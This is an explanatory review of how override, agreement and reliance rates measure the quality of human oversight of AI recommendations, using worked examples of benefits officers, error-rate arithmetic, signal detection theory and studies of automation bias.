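# Override and Intervention Rates as Measures of Human Control over AI Systems

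## Nominal and real human involvement in automated decisions

Many organizations let software propose decisions that a person then accepts, changes or rejects. For example, a program may recommend that a welfare office refuse a claim, or a coding assistant may propose deleting a file. This review is usually called human oversight, and laws in many countries require it for important decisions. To judge whether the oversight is real, people often measure how frequently reviewers decide differently from the software. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers replace with a different decision.

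Suppose two officers, Ruth and Daniel, work in the same benefits office. Both receive 400 applications a month, each with a software recommendation to pay or refuse. Ruth opens the file and compares the declared income with the payslips before deciding. In a typical month she finds four mistaken recommendations and overrides them. Daniel confirms whatever is on the screen, except in four cases where he overrides the recommendation because the applicant happened to telephone him. The office's log records the recommendation, final decision, officer's name and time for each case. For each officer, it shows 396 confirmed recommendations and four overrides, an override rate of 1%. The recorded times do little to distinguish the two officers if Daniel leaves his cases open while he answers his mail.

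Suppose an update makes the software read some annual incomes as monthly ones, so that 40 of next month's recommendations are wrong. Ruth will catch most of them, while Daniel will catch only those whose applicants telephone. The two officers would have handled wrong recommendations differently before the update too, but in a month with few errors, the log could show little of that difference.

### Before, during and after

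How much an approval is worth as evidence depends partly on where the person stands in the process. In Ruth's office, nothing happens until an officer acts, so every case includes a human act, even if it is a single click. Software companies have applied this arrangement to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction and stop at some steps to ask the user's permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that such a user must do their own work while judging whether each proposed action is safe. People often call this having a "human in the loop", but the phrase also covers people who label data or give feedback, in which case no action has to wait for them.

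An operator, by contrast, watches a machine that acts on its own and may stop or redirect it, as a safety driver does in a self-driving test car. Here doing nothing amounts to consent. Neither an attentive shift without trouble nor a shift spent half asleep leaves any record. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, observes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the operator also needs enough time to react and controls that work quickly. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can then still act before the output takes effect.

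Human review after an automated decision takes effect comes too late to prevent the initial harm. An auditor may sample finished cases, or a person who has lost a benefit may ask for a human to look again. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a serious weakness of the second route, which is that it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask. Relying on these requests also gives the reviewer an unrepresentative selection of cases.

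Some later review does not change individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which a developer monitors a system's results over many cases and retrains or redesigns it. A hospital that notices its scan-reading software getting worse and has it retrained has exercised control, quite possibly more than a radiologist who corrects one report, but the retraining does not count as an override.

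### The events that organizations count

Records of these arrangements contain five kinds of event. People often use the terms for them interchangeably, which makes rates from different fields look more comparable than they are.

| Event | What an entry records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A reviewer replaced the output with a different decision | Whether the replacement was better |
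| Edit | A reviewer kept part of the output and changed the rest | Whether the change touched a comma or the conclusion |
| Rejection | A reviewer turned the output down and put nothing in its place | Whether the output was wrong or merely unwanted |
| Interruption | An operator stopped a system in the middle of its work | Whether danger, impatience or a new plan lay behind the stop |
| Disengagement | Autonomous driving mode ended because of a detected failure or because safety required a human takeover | Whether the person or the vehicle noticed the trouble first |

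Intervention is the wider term, covering any human act that changes what a running system does. Only some disengagements are interventions, since a car that detects its own fault can end autonomous mode before the driver notices. "Disengagement" also has an older and broader sense. Parasuraman and Riley, in a paper on how people use and misuse automation, count any voluntary switching on or off by an operator as "use", so a pilot who turns off the autopilot because she wants to fly for a while has disengaged it.

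All five events are departures from what the system would otherwise have done. Where a person must approve each output, the log also contains approvals, which make up nearly all of its entries and are difficult to interpret.

### Automation bias

Daniel has some reason to trust the screen, since it has nearly always been right. Such experience can lead to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence contradicts it. This bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

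In their classic review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) examined automation bias and a related problem, complacency, in which people monitor a machine poorly because other tasks compete for their attention. They concluded that attention plays a central part in both. Automation bias appeared in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. An office therefore cannot assume that promoting Daniel or adding a colleague's signature below his will solve his problem.

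*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a more recent review, focuses on work with AI systems. It covers 35 experimental studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. In an experiment with one of the starkest results, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested scores that purportedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among highly experienced ones, so experience gave only partial protection.

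Romeo and Conti also describe three studies that found no automation bias. In one of them, on employment decisions, participants followed the algorithm selectively, when its advice matched stereotypes they already held. When scores were low, they were more willing to end the contracts of teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers with similar scores. People who decide this way are not deferring to the algorithm, but their agreement with it is not evidence of good judgment. Training can also help more than the 2010 conclusion might suggest. In a study of wound assessment, professionals with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations. This finding is compatible with the 2010 conclusion if training can reduce the bias without eliminating it, which is also how Green reads the older research.

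Experimenters most often measure the bias by how often people agree with incorrect recommendations, which requires someone who knows the right answer. Other studies measure how often people abandon their own answer for the machine's, or compute the "weight of advice", the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance they could have moved. Someone who first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. Both measures require a judgment recorded before the advice appears. The benefits office's log records neither the right answer nor the officer's first opinion, so the office could not compute any of these measures from it.

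Automation bias may also cover two different failings. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the bias weak when people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. On its account, weak bias resembles complacency and may amount to negligence. The paper's concern about strong bias is that it interferes with the operator's agency and with the duty to exercise human judgment. Daniel's bias is weak. A colleague who read the payslip, saw that it contradicted the recommendation and still pressed "confirm" would show strong bias.

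### Green's case against oversight policies

If people are this prone to go along with machines, laws that rely on them to catch the machines' mistakes have a problem. Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents on the human oversight of government algorithms, from legislation to the manuals of risk-assessment tools. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them assume people can provide this oversight, an assumption their drafters had not tested.

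He argues that a rule against solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a human whose role is nominal, and may even encourage agencies to add one. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the research he cites finds that they judge the quality of algorithmic predictions badly, discounting accurate ones and relying on inaccurate ones. He notes one exception, an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, and explanations of the algorithm's output, a common aid to oversight, can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more.

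Green's other criticism is political, and it would hold even if the reviewers were merely mediocre. Putting a human in the process makes a poor system look acceptable and shifts blame to people lower in the organization. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". In Green's view, the people most responsible were those who chose to buy and use such a system, and having a detective between the match and the arrest gave them someone else to blame. Gaube and colleagues call this danger an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

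There is some evidence that poor oversight can be improved. One experiment in Romeo and Conti's review tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for instance by having them decide before seeing its suggestion. This reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but participants liked it less because it was harder work. Another study found that people who decide first may then cling to their answer, or become complacent once the AI's suggestion matches it. In a third study, on personnel selection, people who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but reminding them of their responsibility had no significant effect.

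Mitchell and colleagues want a similar redesign for AI agents, with deliberate points of friction in the software and rotation of overseers to keep them attentive. They add that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight needs, so a design has to maintain those skills as well as assist the reviewer.

Green accepts that some improvement is likely, but he calls its extent an open empirical question and doubts that design can close the gap. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, then ask those same people to check the predictions, which is harder than making them. He also thinks the policies require incompatible things, consistency from the machine and flexibility from the human. His example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing and upheld the sentence on the ground that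 the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence. That seems right for a rule applied to every case, but a score that makes no difference to one defendant's sentence could still properly change another's.

The experiments support the redesigners on one point, because they show that the way a task is set up changes how many wrong recommendations people accept. The redesigners have a weaker answer to the charge about legitimacy. Even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system just, and a count of their corrections has no bearing on whether the agency should have bought it. But the two sides are closer on the practical question than they look, because Green does not propose to remove the humans. He wants agencies to show by experiment, before they adopt an algorithm, that people can oversee it, and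 to keep monitoring how people use it afterwards. Both positions therefore depend on being able to tell good oversight from bad.

### A decision or a signature

Some of the guidance that Green surveyed would treat decisions as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. He objects that a system that needs a great many overrides should be repaired or abandoned. This test would also misclassify Ruth's decisions, because her override rate is low only because the software is usually right.

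High agreement can also be mistaken for evidence that human involvement is only nominal. The EDPS cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. The EDPS may be right, but officers who weighed each case carefully would also frequently follow a good tool, so frequent agreement alone does not show whether the officers exercised their own judgment.

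A person's involvement in an automated decision is real if they would have reached a different result had the case been different, or had the recommendation in the same case been wrong, and nominal if they would have approved it regardless. Lack of power can make involvement nominal as easily as lack of attention can. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardize school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no authority to alter the algorithm, however closely the members examined it.

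One way to distinguish officers who decide cases from those who only sign them is to record which documents each officer opens. This would separate Ruth from Daniel, unless Daniel started opening documents without reading them. It would not separate Ruth from the colleague who reads the payslip, sees the contradiction and confirms the recommendation anyway. To tell those two apart, someone has to know that the recommendation was wrong and see what each officer did with it.

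## The arithmetic of an override rate

Ruth and Daniel both override 1% of the recommendations they see. An override rate counts overrides that correct a wrong output together with overrides that spoil a correct one. Suppose that in a typical month each of their piles contains four mistakes. Ruth finds all four, so all four of her overrides are corrections. Daniel overrides the recommendations for the four applicants who telephoned him. If those recommendations were correct, he has missed all four mistakes and added four more.

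Let e be the AI's error rate (the share of its outputs that are wrong), h the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override) and f the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that they override). Wrong outputs that reviewers override then make up e·h of all cases, and correct outputs that they override make up (1 − e)·f. The override rate O is the sum:

O = e·h + (1 − e)·f

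For Ruth, e is 1%, h is 100% and f is zero. For Daniel, e is also 1%, but h is zero and f is 4/396, or just over 1%. Both sums come to 1%.

A log of decisions gives only O, which leaves one equation with three unknowns, e, h and f. Even if e is known from another source, h and f remain undetermined. If O is 3% and e is 10%, for instance, h could be anything from zero (with f at 3.3%) to 30% (with f at zero). Knowing e does limit the possible values, however. Reviewers cannot override more incorrect outputs than they override in total, so h is at most O/e. And when O is larger than e, reviewers must have overridden some correct outputs, amounting to at least O − e of all cases.

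### Three offices with the same rate

Three hypothetical offices each handle 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override about 3% of them. The careful office's system is wrong in 2% of cases, and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors and override 1.2% of the correct outputs. The struggling office's system is wrong in 10% of cases, and its reviewers catch 20% of the errors and override 1.1% of the correct outputs. The random office's system is also wrong in 10% of cases, and its reviewers override a random 3% of outputs without looking at them, so h and f are both 3%.

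| Per 10,000 outputs | Careful office | Struggling office | Random office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 180 | 200 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs let through | 20 | 800 | 970 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 118 | 99 | 270 |
| All overrides | 298 | 299 | 300 |

Uncaught errors make up 0.2% of all cases at the careful office, 8% at the struggling office and 9.7% at the random office. The random office lets through nearly fifty times as many errors as the careful one, although the override rates are the same after rounding.

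The EDPS calls oversight effective when the human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues add that good oversight should also limit the risks that human intervention introduces. For yes-or-no decisions, the net effect is easy to compute. Review changes the share of wrong decisions from e to e·(1 − h) + (1 − e)·f. It lowers the share from 2% to 1.4% at the careful office and from 10% to 9% at the struggling one, but raises it from 10% to 12.4% at the random office.

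Checking whether overrides were justified would expose the random office, where only one override in ten corrects an error, but it would rank the struggling office slightly above the careful one, at 67% to 60%. The struggling office's failures are among the outputs that its reviewers confirmed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends auditing a sample of the agreements too. Among 200 confirmed outputs, an auditor would expect about 16 errors at the struggling office and probably none at the careful one. An auditor who can recognize errors can estimate e, h and f by checking both the overrides and the agreements. An office can also measure h directly by planting errors.

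### Sensitivity and the willingness to object

A reviewer who overrides everything will have both a catch rate and a false override rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, separates a reviewer's ability to recognize errors from their willingness to override.

Suppose that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer overrides whenever the suspicion passes a certain line. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line, and a reviewer with a high criterion needs a lot of evidence before objecting. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the standard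 formulas:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ · [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The careful office has a d′ of about 3.5, and the struggling office has a d′ of 1.45. At the random office, h equals f, so d′ is zero.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and criterion. Problems with sensitivity and criterion need different remedies. Putting the payslip next to the declared income on Ruth's screen would probably raise her sensitivity, whereas telling her that she objects too seldom might only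 lower her criterion.

Suppose the manager of the struggling office orders its reviewers to override more. They start acting on weaker suspicions and override 10% of correct outputs instead of 1.1%. If their sensitivity (d′) stays at 1.45, their catch rate rises from 20% to 57% and their override rate from 3% to almost 15%. They catch 566 errors instead of 200, but they also override 900 correct outputs instead of 99, so wrong final decisions increase from 899 to about 1,330. The order might also have made them read more carefully, which would have raised d′, but the manager could not learn this from the override rate.

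Was the order a mistake? If a missed error does as much harm as a false override, yes. If it does ten times as much harm, the order was an improvement, because the 366 additional catches outweigh the 801 additional false overrides. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how to calculate the best criterion from the frequency of errors, the reviewer's sensitivity and the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the simplest version,

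c* = (1/d′) · ln[((1 − e)/e) · (cost of a false override / cost of a missed error)]

If missing an error is as bad as overriding a correct output, the best criterion for the struggling office is about 1.52, which gives an override rate of 3.3%. Its reviewers were at 1.57 before the order, so they were already overriding about as often as they should, and only better sensitivity could have helped them much. If missing an error is ten times as bad, the best override rate for the same people and the same system is 31%.

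Experiments confirm that the criterion can shift without a change in sensitivity. Benk and Miller gave 290 participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those working alone, but the kind of help had no significant effect on sensitivity or overall accuracy. A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so the result bears on oversight only indirectly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied language models as overseers, found that they became more inclined to reject a recommendation when it came with a more elaborate record of the steps behind it.

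*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the reviewer's task. It reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on topics such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. When people's own judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. The paper counts following correct advice as a hit, which reverses the sign of the criterion but doesn't change d′. These pooled percentages give a d′ of about 0.43, so people who disagreed with the AI could barely tell its good advice from its bad.

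The same paper tests an alternative in which a person and the AI judge independently and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.48, only slightly higher than before. Accuracy still rose by about 4.5 percentage points, because the new procedure overruled the AI about half as often. The AI was right in most disagreements, so people in these datasets would have done better with fewer overrides.

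### When nobody knows the error rate

All these calculations require knowing which outputs were wrong. A lender might use software that recommends approving or refusing each loan. If the lender refuses an applicant, nobody will find out whether he would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases receive a "label", here the record of repayment or default.

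The problem affects recommended approvals and refusals in opposite ways. When the reviewer confirms a recommended approval, the lender sees whether the borrower repays, and so learns of missed errors. If the reviewer overrides it, there is no loan, and nobody learns whether the override was right. When the software recommends refusal, the lender can judge the overrides, because those applicants get loans, but it can't judge the confirmations. A reviewer who confirms every refusal, including hundreds of unjust ones, therefore leaves no evidence of those errors.

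The lender also can't extrapolate from the refusals that reviewers did override. If they overrode ten refusals and eight of the borrowers repaid, it doesn't follow that 80% of all refusals were wrong, because the reviewers presumably chose the most promising applicants. The lender could approve a small random sample of the refused applicants and see how many repay, but it would have to accept some losses, and an office deciding on bail could hardly release people at random. Ruth's office is better off because whether a claimant met the income limit is a fact about the past, which an auditor can usually establish from the file even after a refusal.

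Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a hiring system selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones. The women's rate is three quarters of the men's, which is numerical evidence of unfairness, but the overseer or a supervisor must often judge whether the system is actually unfair. With ten candidates of each sex, the gap amounts to one person. It also appears only in the totals, so a reviewer who looks at one application at a time has no particular output to override. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once. An office must choose one before it can determine e, and under a different definition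 some catches would be false overrides.

An AI's error rate may change after it has been measured. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants, from final-year medical students to senior physicians, classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. Over four blocks of ten recordings, its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly whether anything had changed. This was a laboratory task with an unusually steep decline, but it suggests that an organization should not rely on its reviewers' impressions to estimate e.

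### Cases that attract more scrutiny

The identity uses single values for e, h and f, but reviewers read some cases more carefully than others. Suppose an office handles 9,000 routine cases and 1,000 it has marked as risky. The software is wrong in 1% of the routine cases. Reviewers barely look at these cases, catching 10% of the errors and overriding no correct outputs. The software is wrong in 20% of the risky cases, where reviewers catch 90% of the errors and override 5% of the correct outputs.

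The override rate is 22% for the risky cases, 0.1% for the routine ones and 2.3% overall. The same reviewers can look vigilant or inattentive depending on which figure the office publishes, and neither impression would be quite fair. They sensibly spend their limited time mostly on the risky cases, but 81 of the 101 errors they miss are in the routine ones. If the number of risky cases doubled to 2,000 out of 10,000, the overall rate would rise to 4.5% without any change in how the reviewers work.

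An office can avoid some of this confusion by reporting the groups separately. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording each override with a risk level, graded by how much harm a wrong output could do. The scale would be fixed before data collection so that nobody could adjust it to suit the results. This is a concept paper, and it leaves the link between its measures and real outcomes to later research. The risk level also doesn't measure how likely an output is to be wrong. Reviewers may have good reason to override a high-stakes recommendation on slight evidence, even when it is very likely to be right, because a missed error would do so much harm.

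### Fixed thresholds

The policies that Green surveyed do not define "meaningful" oversight, so a numerical test is attractive. Under one rule of thumb, an override rate below a fixed level, such as 5%, proves that reviewers are not paying attention.

Under this rule, even a perfect reviewer would fail if the system were wrong less than 5% of the time. A perfect reviewer catches every error and overrides no correct outputs, so h is 100%, f is zero and O equals e. The careful office also fails, while an office whose reviewers override 6% of outputs at random passes.

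High override rates are not reassuring either. The figures from Berger and colleagues imply that people overrode the AI in about 24% of cases and that more than half of those overrides replaced correct advice. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, where every recommendation was wrong, participants overrode 58% of them, which is far above any likely threshold, but still accepted the other 42%.

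A threshold also gives reviewers a target. If the careful office's reviewers wanted to reach 5%, they could override another 200 or so outputs that they would otherwise have confirmed. Almost all of those outputs would be correct, so the number of wrong decisions would rise from 138 to about 340. In small samples, reviewers can also fail the test by chance. A reviewer whose long-run override rate is 6% has more than a one-in-four chance of recording fewer than five overrides in a batch of 100 cases.

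A low override rate becomes informative when someone has independently measured the system's error rate. If an audit shows that the system is wrong in 12% of cases and reviewers override only 3%, they can be correcting at most a quarter of its errors. This does not prove that they were inattentive, because they may have read every file closely and found nothing that revealed the mistake.

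## Agreement rates and what they leave out

Organizations often report an agreement rate instead of an override rate. When reviewers answer yes-or-no questions with the AI's output in front of them, the agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate. All three offices in the earlier example could therefore advertise that their reviewers agree with the system 97% of the time. The term also covers cases in which a person and an AI, or two people, judge the same files separately. Such a comparison can reveal more, but the raw percentage tends to make the agreement look stronger than it is.

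### Agreement by chance

If a reviewer and an AI each approve 95% of applications independently and at random, they agree 90.5% of the time. They both approve 90.25% of the applications (95% of 95%) and both refuse 0.25% (5% of 5%).

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two judges exceed that level:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each judge chooses each answer. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the random pair, pₒ and pₑ are both 90.5%, so kappa is zero.

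Kappa is hard to interpret when one answer is very common. If two judges who each approve 95% of applications agree in 95% of cases, their kappa is only 0.47. If they each approved half of the applications, the same agreement rate would give 0.90. The lower figure is partly justified, because out of 1,000 applications each judge refuses 50, and they agree on only 25 of those refusals. But it is also unstable. In a batch of 100 applications, agreeing on two more cases would raise agreement to 97% and kappa from 0.47 to 0.68. An older index avoids this by assuming that chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 50%. It gives 0.90 in both examples, but it also gives 0.81 to two judges who each approve 95% of applications at random.

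Neither index helps much if the reviewer saw the AI's output before deciding. Daniel, who confirms nearly everything on his screen, would have a kappa close to 1, because kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement that comes from copying the AI.

### Before and after the advice

Experimenters separate copying from independent agreement by asking people for a decision before showing them the AI's. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and must pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they read it, before predicting again.

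Suppose the benefits office tries this with two more officers, Sofia and Martin, on 100 old applications whose correct answers it knows. The AI is right on 80. The two officers happen to make identical first decisions, which are right on 72.

| First decision | AI's recommendation | Cases | Sofia ends up with the AI's answer | Martin ends up with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
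| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All cases | | 100 | 86 | 86 |

Both officers agreed with the AI in 68 cases before they saw its advice and in 86 afterwards. An ordinary log would record only the 86. The difference of 18 cases is the AI's influence on their decisions. In the other 68, they would have given the same answer without it.

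Early agreement is better evidence of independent judgment than late agreement, but it has limits. If the developers trained the software on the office's past decisions, it may have learned the officers' mistakes. People may also become complacent once the AI's answer matches their own, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites a similar finding. That would make the eight cases where the officer and the AI were both wrong especially hard to catch.

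### Measures that use the first decision

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice, mentioned earlier:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from an initial estimate toward the advice, is undefined when the two match. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) notes that the average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, but it models advice-taking as a choice between declining, adopting and compromising, which an average can hide. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move 30% of the way, or from three who adopt the advice outright and seven who ignore it. An office would have more reason to worry about the three who adopt it outright.

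Yes-or-no decisions leave no room for compromise, so researchers use the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Sofia and Martin each switched in 18 of their 32 disagreements, or 56%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, of which eight reported agreement rates and eight reported switch rates. They point out that neither measure shows whether people relied on the AI when it was right.

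Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios to fill this gap. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Sofia has a RAIR of 15/20 and an RSR of 9/12, both 75%. Martin has a RAIR of 11/20, or 55%, and an RSR of 5/12, or 42%. He switched at about the same rate whether the AI was right or wrong. Their agreement and switch rates were identical, but Sofia's final decisions were right in 84 cases and Martin's in 76. Schemmer and colleagues consider a person's reliance on an AI appropriate if the two together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding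 standard of effective oversight. The AI alone was right in 80 cases, so only Sofia meets this standard.

Sofia overrode nine of the AI's 20 errors, so her catch rate, as defined in the previous section, was 45%. Her RSR is higher because it leaves out the eight errors that she had also made herself. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases of initial agreement because nobody can tell whether a person who gives the same answer throughout relied on the AI or on themselves. That is reasonable in a study of advice, but for the applicants those eight cases are errors that nobody caught. Neither ratio counts cases where the person and the AI disagree and are both wrong, which can happen when a task has more than two possible answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, lay people chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue before and after receiving advice.

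Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half of the participants also saw, as an explanation, which words had influenced the AI. The model's normal accuracy was 86%, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was borderline statistically significant, while RSR changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%.

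Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 28% of those where it was wrong. These similar rates suggest that they resisted wrong advice mainly because they seldom changed their minds at all. The paper instead takes the high RSR as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. Reporting only the RSR would have made them look like good overseers.

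### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

Even the pair of ratios depends on how each decision turned out. If an AI is right nine times in ten and nothing in the file suggests a problem, following it is sensible, even on the occasion when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that counting outcomes can produce contradictory diagnoses. Martin, for example, accepted 15 wrong recommendations and rejected nine correct ones, so he seems to rely on the AI too much. But he would have been right more often if he had accepted every recommendation, which suggests he relies on it too little.

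Their framework compares a person's score with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve by choosing, in each case, between the person's first answer and the AI's. It needs four quantities, given here with the scores from the example:

- The baseline is the better result of always following the AI or never following it. For both officers this is 80.
- The benchmark, R, is the score of someone who makes the best possible choice in every disagreement. At least one of the two answers was right in 92 cases, so R is 92.
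- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the officer did. With 18 switches, all of them well chosen, it is 90.
- The officer's actual score, B, is 84 for Sofia and 76 for Martin.

Dividing by the distance from baseline to benchmark (Δ, here 12) gives two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

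Both officers have a reliance loss of 2/12, or 17%, because they followed the AI in 18 disagreements and should have followed it in 20. Sofia's discrimination loss is 6/12, or 50%. Martin's is 14/12, or 117%, which exceeds 100% because he did worse than the baseline. Telling Martin to trust the AI a little more would address his smaller problem but not his larger one, which is that he follows it on the wrong occasions.

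A score of 92 is attainable only if the files always contain enough information to show which answer is right. If they don't, the best attainable score is lower, and no one could have avoided some of the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more conservative benchmark by grouping similar cases.

They applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even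 an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also considering their answers.

A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a similar split. It compared a single combined recommendation with separate recommendations for each type of data the AI had used, each with and without written explanations. Its main score counted both following correct advice and overriding wrong advice as successes. Explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points with the combined recommendation and by 3.8 with separate ones. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. Explanations made people follow the AI more, by similar amounts whether it was right or wrong, which improves the score when the AI is usually right. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped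 people recognize bad advice.

Explanations sometimes help people accept good advice but make them worse at rejecting bad advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only the features behind the AI's answer, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation.

### Differences between reviewers

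None of these measures shows whether an applicant would have fared differently with another officer. An office can find out by assigning files at random, so that each officer receives a similar mix. If one officer then overrides 32 of 400 recommendations (8%) and another overrides 8 of 400 (2%), chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the two would have decided at least 6% of the same files differently. A smaller gap, such as 18 overrides against 12, is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

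Random assignment matters because managers often give difficult files to their best people. A senior officer who receives the applications with missing payslips will probably override more often than her colleagues, even if they all work the same way.

A gap between officers' override rates shows that the result depends partly on who reviews the case, which is some evidence against the view that every officer simply approves the system's recommendations. It doesn't show which officer is right. The officer with 32 overrides may be catching errors that her colleague misses, or she may be refusing people who qualify. Finding out requires checking the decisions themselves, as field studies of judges and caseworkers have tried to do.

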